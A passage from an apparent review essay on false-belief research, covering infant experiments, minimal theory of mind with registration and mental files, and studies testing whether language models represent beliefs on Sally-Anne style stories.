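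A habit of returning to the side where Clara had just shown them the toy would also explain the infants' choices in the main condition of all four experiments, without any reference to Ruth. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, Ruth left the toy on the same side where Clara revealed it. In Experiment 3, Ruth left it on the opposite side, and the 16 infants who did not search there went to the side where they had seen the toy. Across the four experiments, 18, 17, 16 and 18 infants went to the side where Clara had shown it to them.

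The case for belief attribution therefore depends on the comparison condition, where infants had seen the same reveal but mostly lacked the preference. Ruth walked out just before they searched, which could have distracted them, so the result may have nothing to do with belief. But she did the same in Experiment 3, and 18 infants still went to the side where the toy had appeared. Kovács and colleagues suggest that the last place the infants saw the toy may have biased them in that experiment. If so, it is hard to see why the same bias did not appear in the comparison condition of Experiment 1. Neither explanation fits all eight numbers well. The researchers counted 96 infants and excluded another 53, about half of them because they did not choose a box in one or both test trials.

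### How reliable the infant evidence is

The experiments measured where the infants themselves searched. They didn't test whether the infants could say what Ruth thought or predict what she would do, so the results are evidence about Ruth's belief only if other people's beliefs tend to sway infants. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* offers some support for this, reporting that another person's belief can distort nine-month-olds' memory of where an object is. But by 18 months, infants looked towards the object's real location whether the other person was right or wrong. The 15-month-olds in the experiments with Ruth fall between these ages. They may have been easier to sway because they had no memory of the toy's final location for Ruth's belief to distort.

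There are also wider doubts about infant false-belief tests. In an influential experiment, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) found that two-year-olds looked in advance towards the place where a mistaken person would reach. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to get this result with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then, in a preregistered study, with 78 children aged 25 months. Southgate and Csibra then joined a further attempt with 160 children in two laboratories. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, report that only about half the children looked towards the place where the person was about to act. This is a problem with the test itself, because it can't show what children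 think about beliefs if they don't anticipate actions at all.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy tallied 65 published and unpublished studies with infants, children and adults. Failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes, according to a manuscript in the psychologist Lucie Zimmer's dissertation. *Longer looking to agent with false belief* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) used films from the 2010 experiment by Kovács, Téglás and Endress and found that seven-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, looked longer at a character with a false belief than at one with a true belief. Even this positive result requires infants to register only that the character's information is out of date, so it is little evidence of whether they know what the character believes.

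In the largest study so far, ManyBabies, an international group of infant laboratories, deliberately chose an easier question, whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, showed cartoons of a chase to 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The chaser knew where the other character was hiding in some cartoons but not in others. Adults looked ahead to the hiding place when the chaser knew about it and had no such preference when it didn't. Toddlers looked there in both cases, and more when the chaser didn't know, which nobody had predicted. Zimmer, who took part in the study, thinks the timing of the cartoons or the demands of the task may explain the toddlers' result, since other research suggests that children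 this young are sensitive to what people know.

Testing more participants may not settle the matter. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of ManyBabies projects, several of which found no effect or the opposite of what researchers expected. They point out that a large sample makes an effect easier to detect but does not show whether a longer look means surprise, interest or confusion.

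None of these replications repeated the search test with Ruth and Clara, so they do not refute its result. But an infant who passes that test by attributing a belief has to understand that Ruth knows where the toy is when the infant does not, and that Ruth has missed what Clara did. The ManyBabies toddlers were older and did not clearly show even a simpler understanding of knowledge and ignorance. The claim that infants use empty belief files is best treated as unproven.

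### Empty files and holder-tracking

The case for empty files in adults does not depend on the evidence from infants. An adult can think that someone knows where a key is without knowing its location herself, and can fill in the location after seeing that person go to a flowerpot. Until then, the adult has recorded only who holds the belief, what it is about and perhaps whether it is out of date. This holder-tracking is a normal stage in attributing a belief, so finding it in a language model would not show that the model cannot attribute beliefs.

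It would not show that the model can, either. Someone who knows that Sally has a belief, but not what it is, can fill in the content when the information arrives. A model might have only a marker that Sally is out of date, with no way to represent what she believes. A story can separate these cases. Sally looks into a red, a green and a blue box and sees which one holds the marble, but the story does not reveal which. After she leaves, Anne moves the marble from the red box to the blue one. A model with only the marker can rule out the blue box but has to guess between red and green. A model that can fill in the missing content, either as it reads or when it reaches the question, will answer red. The test would need versions that name the boxes in different orders and have Anne open the green one too, since otherwise a model could answer correctly by picking the first box Anne touches or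 the first one mentioned.

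## Tracking agents, objects and places without representing beliefs

Someone who knows nothing about toxins can still avoid most spoiled food by refusing whatever smells bad. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) ask whether beliefs have "something like an odour", a simpler thing that usually accompanies them and that an observer could track instead. They propose registration, the link between a person, an object and a place already discussed as a rival explanation for several results. Their account is detailed enough to show which false-belief tests a system could pass by using registration and which it should fail.

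Butterfill and Apperly were partly trying to explain conflicting findings about adults. In some experiments, such as the one by Kovács, Téglás and Endress, people seemed to track a bystander's belief automatically. In others, people took longer to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than one about the facts, which suggests that they work out beliefs only when they need to. Butterfill and Apperly propose that adults have a fast but limited way of tracking beliefs and a slower, more flexible one.

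### Goals, encounters and registrations

The theory's first principle is that bodily movements form units directed at goals, where a goal is the outcome a movement is for. An observer who sees a hand move towards a cup can treat getting the cup as the movement's goal without attributing an intention to anyone.

An agent's field is the set of objects close enough, well enough lit and unobstructed enough for the agent to perceive. An agent encounters an object when the object is in its field. Encountering resembles perceiving but doesn't include how the object looks to the agent. The second principle is that agents cannot aim an action at an object they have never encountered. Scrub-jays, which hide food for later, could use this principle to protect their stores. When another bird is watching, they prefer to hide food far away from it, in the dark or behind a barrier.

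An agent registers an object at a place if the agent most recently encountered it there. The registration is correct if the object is still there. The third principle is that an agent must register an object correctly to succeed in an action aimed at it. The fourth is that an agent will act as if the object were where the agent registers it.

An observer who has only the third principle can predict that a misinformed agent will fail, but not where the agent will go. In an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), a low-ranking chimpanzee went for a piece of food more often if the experimenters had moved it while a dominant rival couldn't see than if the rival had watched. The third principle may be enough to explain this, because the low-ranking chimpanzee only had to expect the rival to fail. Holder-tracking would also be enough for that.

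### Sally and Anne by registration

An observer can use the full set of principles to solve the Sally-Anne problem. When Sally puts the marble in the basket, it is in her field, so she encounters and registers it there. She leaves, and Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally does not encounter it in the box, so she still registers it in the basket, and her registration is now incorrect. The third principle predicts that she won't find the marble when she comes back for it, and the fourth predicts that she will go to the basket.

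The observer has stored only Sally, the marble and the basket, plus a rule about how agents behave. The same method works for the true-belief version, in which Sally watches Anne move the marble. Sally encounters the marble in the box, so the observer stores the box in place of the basket.

Registration is richer than holder-tracking because it includes a place, so it works with any number of boxes. But it is much simpler than belief. One registration cannot contain another, so an observer can't use it to represent what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Registration also requires a real object that the agent has encountered, so it can't represent the belief of a child who looks under the bed for a monster.

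### One object, two descriptions

A registration, unlike a belief, leaves out how the agent thinks of the object, and this is the most useful difference for testing. Suppose Susi watches someone put a ball in box 1. The ball is also a rattle, but she does not know this. Later the person takes it out hidden in both hands, shakes it so that she hears the noise, tells her it is a rattle, and puts it in box 2. Susi now believes that the ball is in box 1 and the rattle is in box 2, although they are the same object.

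A registration cannot represent this because it links Susi to the object itself, which is also why it cannot separate Superman from Clark Kent. Similarly, anyone standing to the left of the ball is also to the left of the rattle, whether or not they know that the two are the same object.

An observer who tracks only registrations must therefore expect Susi to look for the ball and the rattle in the same box. Butterfill and Apperly call this kind of predictable failure a signature limit. The same limit applies to the opposite mistake, when someone sees two identical balls at different times and takes them for one.

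### Children and the ball that rattles

Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson had already found that children have trouble with objects like this. They showed four- to six-year-olds an ordinary eraser and a die that was also an eraser. A puppet, Heinz, saw both but did not learn that the die was an eraser. Children who could pass a false-belief test said that Heinz did not know this. But when asked where he would look for an eraser, they chose at random between the two objects. Rakoczy and colleagues (2015) simplified the test by using only one object with two identities, and children who passed the false-belief test had no trouble with this version.

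Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015), in *Mental files and belief*, found that children had the same trouble in a version that should have been easier. They told the story about Susi, a puppet, to 51 children aged three and a half to seven. In one version, Susi was away when the experimenter showed that the ball was also a rattle. In the other, she saw this, so she knew everything the child knew and should have looked for the ball in box 2.

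The researchers grouped the children by how they did on two other questions, not by age. One was an ordinary false-belief question, and the other was a second-order question about whether Susi would say she knew where a marble was. Twelve children failed the ordinary question, 24 passed only that one, and 14 passed both (the published counts add up to 50). Of the children who passed only the ordinary question, at least 80% were right when Susi did not know about the rattle, but only 20% were right when she did. The rest said she would look for the ball in box 1, although she had seen that it was a rattle and had heard that the rattle was going to box 2.

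The researchers repeated these two versions with 32 more children and got a similar pattern. The table shows how many children correctly said where Susi would look for the ball.

| Group | Susi did not know the ball was a rattle | Susi knew |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the ordinary question (6 children) | 50% | 83% |
| Passed only the ordinary question (21) | 81% | 24% |
| Passed both questions (5) | 100% | 80% |

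The first group probably did well when Susi knew because they simply named where the object was. Children usually start to pass the ordinary question at about four and the second-order one about two years later, so the difficulty seems to appear and then disappear between those ages. In the main experiment, the oldest group's improvement remained after the researchers controlled for age and verbal ability.

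Perner and colleagues explain the pattern with mental files, each of which collects information about an object under one label. A child who learns that the ball is also a rattle has a file for each label and a link between them, so new information about the rattle also updates the ball file. To follow Susi's view, the child makes a second set of files for her. The researchers propose that children who have just begun to pass false-belief tests do not copy the link into Susi's set. When Susi hears that the rattle has moved, these children update her rattle file, but her ball file still gives the location as box 1. This produces the right answer if Susi doesn't know that the ball is a rattle, and the wrong one if she does.

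A system could store a separate place for each name, such as "ball, box 1" and "rattle, box 2", without representing how Susi thinks of the object. It would pass the version of the test in which she doesn't know that the ball is also the rattle, and fail only when she does know, so a test needs the second version to detect such a system. The table shows where each kind of system would expect her to look.

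| What the system stores | Susi does not know | Susi knows |
|---|---|---|
| One place for each object (registration) | Same box for both | Same box for both |
| One place for each name | Ball in box 1, rattle in box 2 | Ball in box 1, rattle in box 2 |
| A place and how Susi thinks of the object | Ball in box 1, rattle in box 2 | Box 2 for both |

The middle group of children made the mistake in the second row, but they were doing more than matching names to places. In two further versions, the experimenter described the object as a ball that rattles, and later as "a thing that rattles", but never called it "a rattle". The middle group then got at least 80% right whether or not Susi had learned that the ball rattled, so they took what she had learned into account. According to Perner and colleagues, a phrase like "a thing that rattles" adds information to an existing file, while a new noun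 opens a new one.

The result also rules out the simpler explanation that the children had trouble with true-belief questions in general, as children of about this age often do. Susi's belief is true when she knows about the rattle, but it is also true when she has seen the ball rattle and hears that "a thing that rattles" has moved, and the children handled that version well.

The mental-files account depends on several assumptions about what children copy from one file to another. Perner and colleagues chose these assumptions partly to fit earlier experiments, so the fit is not surprising. The poor results when Susi knew are better evidence for the account, because the researchers predicted them in advance and the rival accounts did not predict them.

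### A limit on fast predictions in adults

Adults can easily explain why Susi would look for the ball in box 1, so if they also have a faster system that uses registrations, its limits should appear only in quick or unintended responses. Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 by recording where three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults looked before an actor reached for something. All three groups looked to the correct place in an ordinary false-belief scene, but to the wrong place when the actor had mistaken a single toy, red on one side and blue on the other, for two toys.

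In *Reaction time profiles of adults’ action prediction reveal two mindreading systems*, Edwards and Low measured response times instead. Forty adults watched an actor who reached for blue things and ignored red ones, or the reverse. In the main test scenes, an object went into a box, a blind blocked the actor's view, and then the object left the box. Participants chose as quickly as possible between a picture of the actor reaching for the box and one of her sitting still. In one task the object was a single-coloured ball. In the other it was a toy dog, red on one side and blue on the other, so that the participant and the actor saw different colours.

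For an actor who liked blue, people in the ball task responded at least 348 milliseconds faster when she wrongly thought a blue ball was in the box than in any other condition. In the dog task, they were fastest, by at least 312 milliseconds, when she wrongly thought a red dog was in the box and so would not reach, though the participants themselves had seen the dog's blue side. They still mostly chose correctly, with errors on 6% of trials in the ball task and 9% in the dog task. A second experiment with 20 students found the same reversal between the two tasks.

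Edwards and Low conclude that the fast system tracked where the actor had last encountered the dog but not which colour she saw. In their account, the system therefore predicted that she would reach, which prepared the participant's hand to move. This explanation is a little awkward, because expecting the actor to reach would have to make participants faster at choosing a picture in which she doesn't.

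Participants may also have simply responded to seeing a blue object go into the box, without tracking the actor at all. In the practice videos, the actor reached whenever participants saw this happen, and the fastest condition in each task began with the same sight. The experiments included no true-belief scenes, which would have helped to check this. The results fit the predicted limit but are not strong evidence that the fast system uses registrations.

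### Objections to minimal theory of mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks infants already have basic concepts of mental states, and that they fail harder tests for other reasons. He argues that tests with two-sided objects are hard because people must mentally rotate the object to work out what someone else sees. Edwards and Low reply that people were very accurate in both their tasks, and that other researchers have found the limit in tests that need no rotation.

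Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon reported that 18-month-olds can attribute to someone a mistake about an object's identity. They used two toy penguins, only one of which came apart. The two looked the same when the first was assembled, and infants seemed to expect an actor to confuse them. Butterfill and Apperly answer that the infants needed to think only about kinds of penguin. The actor could reason that the visible penguin is the solid kind and that one of each kind is always present, so the hidden one must come apart. That reasoning does not involve mistaking one particular penguin for another. Scott, Joshua Richman and Baillargeon later reported that infants of the same age understand attempts to deceive someone about an object's identity.

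Christensen and Michael, in *From Two Systems to a Multi-Systems Architecture for Mindreading*, argue that registration is too rigid to explain what infants do. In one experiment, 18-month-olds changed their expectations about where an actor would search after someone told her that her toy had moved. She had not encountered it in the new place, so by the basic definition her registration should have stayed the same. In another, an actor pointed to a box and called the toy in it a "sefo", not knowing that someone had swapped it with the toy in a second box. When asked for the sefo, most 17-month-olds fetched the toy from the second box. Butterfill and Apperly acknowledge some of this evidence in a footnote and say that further principles could extend the theory. Christensen and Michael reply that adding a rule for each new situation would soon require far too many rules. They think it is more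 likely that infants combine several systems to build a model of the whole situation, including what the person wants.

They also point out that when Sally walks towards the basket, an observer has to decide whether she wants the marble or the basket, since she has registered both. To choose the marble, the observer needs some idea of what she wants, which the basic principles don't provide. This gap is a serious problem for explaining how infants understand a silent scene. It matters much less for written stories, where the reader is usually told that Sally is looking for her marble. The other argument depends on infant experiments, and many false-belief findings with infants have been hard to replicate.

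Spaulding, in *Commentary on "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, questions whether the theory is about minds at all. Psychologists who think that infants and animals use only rules about behaviour, such as "people look for objects where they last left them", could accept all of its principles. In the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests looking at whether an animal can learn new signs that another animal has registered something. An animal that uses registrations should be able to, while one with a fixed set of cues should not. In the same symposium, Butterfill gave up his and Apperly's argument that registration is part of a theory of mind because it comes between what an agent encounters and what the agent does. He conceded that something non-mental, such as having eaten a certain food, can play a similar role.

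The dispute over whether registration counts as a mental state has little effect on how to interpret a correct answer about Sally, because a system that uses registration has stored the same information either way.

### Two descriptions in language models

Few researchers seem to have tested whether language models can handle two descriptions of one object. The clearest test is in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, both tiny and outdated by 2026 standards.

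They used pairs of sentences that differed only in how they described a person or thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" may not be, since she might not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. To make sure the models could connect the two descriptions, they kept only the pairs that each model could match when prompted. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of a model's activations, to predict whether the two sentences were equivalent.

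The probe got every simple pair right, but it could have done so by checking for a verb such as "wants". To prevent this, Wu and colleagues joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the description in only one of them. Both verbs were now always present, so the answer depended on which clause had changed. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The probe for GPT-2-XL usually answered "equivalent", so it was right on 85.3% of the equivalent pairs but only 15.5% of the others.

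Wu and colleagues also compared the models' representations of the simple sentences without a probe. If the models represented the difference, changing the description should have altered the representation more after verbs like "wants" than after verbs like "speaks". They found no reliable sign of this in either model.

These results are good evidence that the distinction was not easy to read from either model's summary of a sentence. The information could have been elsewhere in the activations or in a form the probe could not use. Wu and colleagues also found signs that models could learn the distinction with further training on meaning, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

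The sentences also test something more general than the story about Susi does. They don't specify whether the woman knows who Gagarin was, so a probe could succeed without finding any record of her own beliefs, by learning which verbs make the choice of description matter and checking which clause had changed.

A better test would give a model both versions of the ball-and-rattle story and ask where Susi will look for each. The version in which she knows is especially important for a language model, because it encounters the objects in a story through their names. A model that tied each name to the last place mentioned with it would pass the version in which Susi doesn't know. The stories should also use unfamiliar objects and characters, since a model could have learned the right answer about Lois Lane and Superman from discussions of that example.

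## False-belief stories given to language models

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use simpler stories than the one about the ball and the rattle. These stories follow the Sally-Anne pattern, and the model completes a sentence or picks one of two answers.

The argument about these tests began in early 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Half were transfer stories, in which someone moves an object while another character is away. The rest were about containers with misleading labels. In one, a container of ice cream in the freezer is labeled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to complete "She loves eating" with "ice cream" or "jam", and the right answer is "jam" because Anna thinks she has found jam. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*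 (Kosinski, 2023) reported that a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

Within weeks, Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) showed that small changes to the stories could produce wrong answers. In one altered story, the container is transparent, so the character can see what it holds, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to the answer that matched the label. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* by Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested alterations like Ullman's more systematically. On the transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time.

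In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. But the final version of Kosinski's paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), scored the models much more strictly. Each task now had a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and a reversed version of all four, and a model had to get all eight right to solve it. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, which again matched six-year-olds. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand, so the models could not have memorised them from older tests.

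In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs. In *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 beat people on false-belief stories but trailed them by about 11 points across a wider range of social tasks. They attributed GPT-4's success partly to the similarity of the stories, in which one person usually moves something without another person knowing, and the model is asked what the second person believes.

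According to Hu and colleagues, Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests do not measure it. The second option seems more plausible for the narrower question of whether models represent what someone believes, because most of these stories have only two possible answers.

### Why the transparent container is hard

Readers have to make several inferences to understand Ullman's altered story correctly. Anna can see into the container because it is transparent, and she must have looked at it because she read its label. She therefore recognised the ice cream and believes it is ice cream. Since she is delighted, ice cream must be what she loves. The story has often served as evidence that models do not understand beliefs at all, but a model could represent beliefs and still miss one of the steps needed to work out what Anna believes.

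Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one step at a time. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times. They also swapped the contents and the labels, in case a model associated certain foods with certain containers. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
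|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
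| She looks at the container and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that she looked at the container helped a little, but both models still chose the label most of the time. Saying that she recognised the contents helped GPT-4 much more. The last two rows are controls for other explanations. The sentence about recognising "what it says" is almost the same length as the one about recognising the contents and puts the same distance between the label and the question, but it helped much less. The sentence about visualising also mentions her mind, but helped only about half as much. Pi and colleagues had not planned these two controls in advance.

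Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge of the world, which it learned from text without ever seeing a transparent bag. Pi and colleagues, however, think that knowing what people learn by looking is a crucial part of theory of mind, so a model that needs to be told this is missing something important.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4's failure did not come from an inability to represent beliefs, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 did represent them. The sentence that helped most comes close to stating that Anna knows what is in the container. A model that had marked her as misinformed could switch the mark to "informed" and answer with the real contents, without storing what she believes.

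The story may also be harder than it looks. In it, Anna reads the label and is then delighted, which suggests that the label delighted her. According to Pi and colleagues, the people in Strachan's study also did fairly badly on the transparent container.

### Newer models on altered stories

The models in that dispute are long out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested newer ones on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. The models were GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude, which was tested with and without reasoning, the text that some models write to work through a problem before answering. All of them got full marks on the ordinary Sally-Anne stories.

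They also did much better on see-through containers. In the new version, a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" holds children's toys. Jake finds it and reads the label. GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning got full marks for their answers about what he believes is inside, while Claude without reasoning got half marks.

Nearly all the models still failed two transfer stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves too. Adu then comes back and enters the room. The questions are where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The expected answer is the aquarium, because he can see the flower there as soon as he walks in. GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. In the other story, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where it is again in plain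 sight. No model got any marks for this story.

When reasoning about the chest, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues do not think Claude was just repeating a familiar pattern. They think the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, and that a model has to work it out from the words "on" and "transparent".

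The expected answers are open to dispute, however. Both stories end by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is true but suggests that he has a false belief. It is also unclear whether the question is about Adu as he opens the door or after he has looked around. De Haan and colleagues did not report how people answer these stories, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the models. All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

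Even if the models' answers were simply wrong, they would not show whether the models represent what Adu believes. If a model fails to infer that Adu can see the aquarium, it will answer "the bag" whether it has stored "Adu thinks the flower is in the bag" or only "Adu is out of date". If it does infer this, it will either replace "bag" with "aquarium" or remove the "out of date" mark, and it will answer correctly in both cases. Alterations like Ullman's test whether a model detects that a belief has changed, which it can do without recording what the belief is.

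A test with more containers provides a little more evidence. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI models a task by the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. A character leaves an object in a blue container, and someone else moves the object and rearranges the containers. The model gives the probability that the character will look in each container. GPT-5 put about 100% on the blue container in every condition. GPT-4o was much less consistent. When told where the object had gone, it sometimes put 100% on the blue container and sometimes on whichever container now stood in the blue one's old position.

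Birch and Bloom's original task has four containers. If the test given to GPT-5 kept all four, GPT-5 could not have picked the blue one just by ruling out the object's real location. But the object starts in the blue container, so a model could also pick it by naming the first container in the story. Children seem to do something like this when the believed location is mentioned first. GPT-5 could also have answered correctly by storing a registration, which is a record of where the character last encountered the object.

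### Too many false beliefs

Models sometimes do well on false-belief stories because they expect people to be wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions this way of passing Kosinski's tasks, and Strachan and colleagues found a possible case in LLaMA2. It beat people on only one test, recognising tactless remarks. Results from further tests, which varied how likely a belief was, suggested that this success was an illusion and that LLaMA2 may have been biased towards saying that people did not know things.

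The clearest sign of the problem is in scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues. The scores are for ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories in the style of Sally and Anne. The table shows how often several models named the object's old place. It assumes that every wrong answer to a true-belief question named that place.

| Model | False-belief questions (old place is right) | True-belief questions (old place is wrong) | Average score |
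|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 34.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 71.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 51.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 40.5% | 68.3% |

At high effort, o3-mini answered almost all the false-belief stories correctly by naming the old place, but it also named the old place in most of the stories where the character knew about the move. More reasoning made it choose the old place more often in both kinds of story, and its average score stayed at about 64%. More reasoning did seem to help o1, which became better at true beliefs and stayed about as good at false ones.

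These models come from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a false-belief score means very little without the true-belief score. Children's scores on true-belief tests also dip, perhaps because they find the question odd, and a model trained on human conversation might respond the same way.

### Forty-one open models

Trott and colleagues used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. They chose these because commercial models are hard to study: developers rarely disclose the training data and often withdraw old versions. In one of the 12 scenarios, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is out. In another version, David watches her move it before he leaves.

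The researchers counted a model as sensitive to what David knows if its relative probabilities for "garage" and "fridge" reliably changed with whether he had seen the move. Fourteen of the 41 models met this standard, all with changes in the right direction. A sensitive model can still get many passages wrong, for instance if it always gives "fridge" the higher probability, but by a smaller margin when David was out. The best score, 74.5%, came from a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The average for all 41 models was 56.4%, not far above guessing.

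Only size reliably predicted a model's score. Scores rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training text and further training to follow instructions made no clear difference. Seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what David knew, but the best scored only 73.4%. Wording the test as a question raised the scores of models trained to follow instructions by less than three points on average.

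The 82.7% for people comes from 613 participants who each completed one passage. Trott and colleagues also tested whether the patterns that models learn from text could account for people's answers. If so, knowing whether David saw the move should not help predict those answers once a model's probabilities are taken into account. It did help, for every model they used. This is evidence that people bring something to the task that these models had not learned, though a larger or better-trained model might learn it from the same kind of text.

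### What "thinks" does to the answer

Half of the passages end with a phrase like "David thinks the wine is in the", and half with one like "David goes to get the wine from the". Both people and models were more likely to choose the garage, where the wine used to be, after "thinks", although the wording should make no difference because David will go wherever he thinks the wine is. This makes their answers more accurate when David missed the move and less accurate when he watched it.

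Trott and colleagues suggest that the effect of "thinks" comes from how people use the word. Someone who says "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" is often allowing that it may not be there, since otherwise they could have said that he knows. If "thinks" often comes before claims that are doubtful or false, a model can learn the connection from text alone. The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, so learning from text could in principle explain it. Such learning could not explain how strongly people responded to what David had seen, because they responded more strongly than any of the models did.

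A single word can change a model's answer without telling it anything about what David saw. If a model associates "thinks" with being wrong, and there are only two places, it can answer correctly by picking the place where the object isn't. A model could therefore pass a test that asks only about false beliefs, and always with "thinks", without representing what David believes.

### Facts first, then beliefs

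To understand what David believes, a reader should first be able to follow what happened to the wine. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) examined whether models learn these abilities in that order. They ran the same 192 passages on versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training.

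Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training. Size alone was not enough, since the largest Pythia model had 12 billion parameters and, like the smaller Pythia models, never did better than guessing. It was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. The smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on four trillion tokens and did no better.

The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model, averaged over the saved copies from its initial training.

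| | Ending with "thinks" | Ending without "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David saw the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

When the passage didn't include the word "thinks", the model mostly named the place where the wine really was. Near the end of the first stage of training, its accuracy on the passages without "thinks" in which David had missed the move suddenly rose, but only to slightly above chance. At about the same time, it got worse at the passages with "thinks" in which he had seen everything. Later training on example answers and people's preferences improved its accuracy on the false-belief passages without "thinks" a good deal, but the word still affected its answers.

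To test whether the model could follow the facts, the researchers also asked where the object was at the start and at the end, who first put it down, and who moved it. The model generally learned to answer the questions about places earlier than the false-belief questions, and it answered them more accurately. It also did well when asked who had moved the object. But when asked who had first put it down, it tended to name the mover again, so its correct answers about the mover may only reflect a tendency to name that character. The evidence that the model learns to follow facts before false beliefs is therefore good for places but rather weak for people.

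Learning one thing before another does not show that the second depends on the first. If the model worked out what David knew from who had done what, it should have been able to say who had put the wine in the garage. Tom Kouwenhoven and two colleagues found that OLMo 2 learns grammar much earlier than it learns to pass false-belief tests, but this does not show that it works out beliefs by grammar alone.

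The most informative result concerns the other character, Marta, who moves the wine to the fridge herself and so always knows where it is. The 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the garage when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It also leaned more towards the garage for Marta when David had missed the move, although his absence doesn't affect what she knows.

This result is a problem even for the idea that the model was tracking who holds a false belief. A model that had recorded David's information as out of date and Marta's as current would have predicted that Marta would go to the fridge. The model seems to have detected that someone in the story was wrong without firmly linking the mistake to David. The result comes from one fairly small model at the end of the first stage of its training, so it may not hold for others. But Kosinski's tasks and the original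 192 passages could not have revealed this error, because they include no questions about a second character.

### How many answers each test allows

A model that records only whose belief is out of date can still answer correctly in a story with two places by ruling out the real one, so the number of possible answers matters more than the number of stories. The last column of the table shows whether a model could pass each of the main tests knowing only the facts and which characters' beliefs are out of date.

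| Test | Possible answers | Characters with a false belief | Main controls | Are the marks enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, 40 tasks | Two | One or none | True beliefs, reversed stories | Yes |
| Pi and colleagues, transparent containers | Two | None | Contents and labels swapped | Yes |
| de Haan and colleagues, transfer stories | Two | One or none | Objects in plain sight, messages from a friend | Yes |
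| Trott and colleagues, 192 passages | Two | One or none | True beliefs, balanced order of places | Yes |
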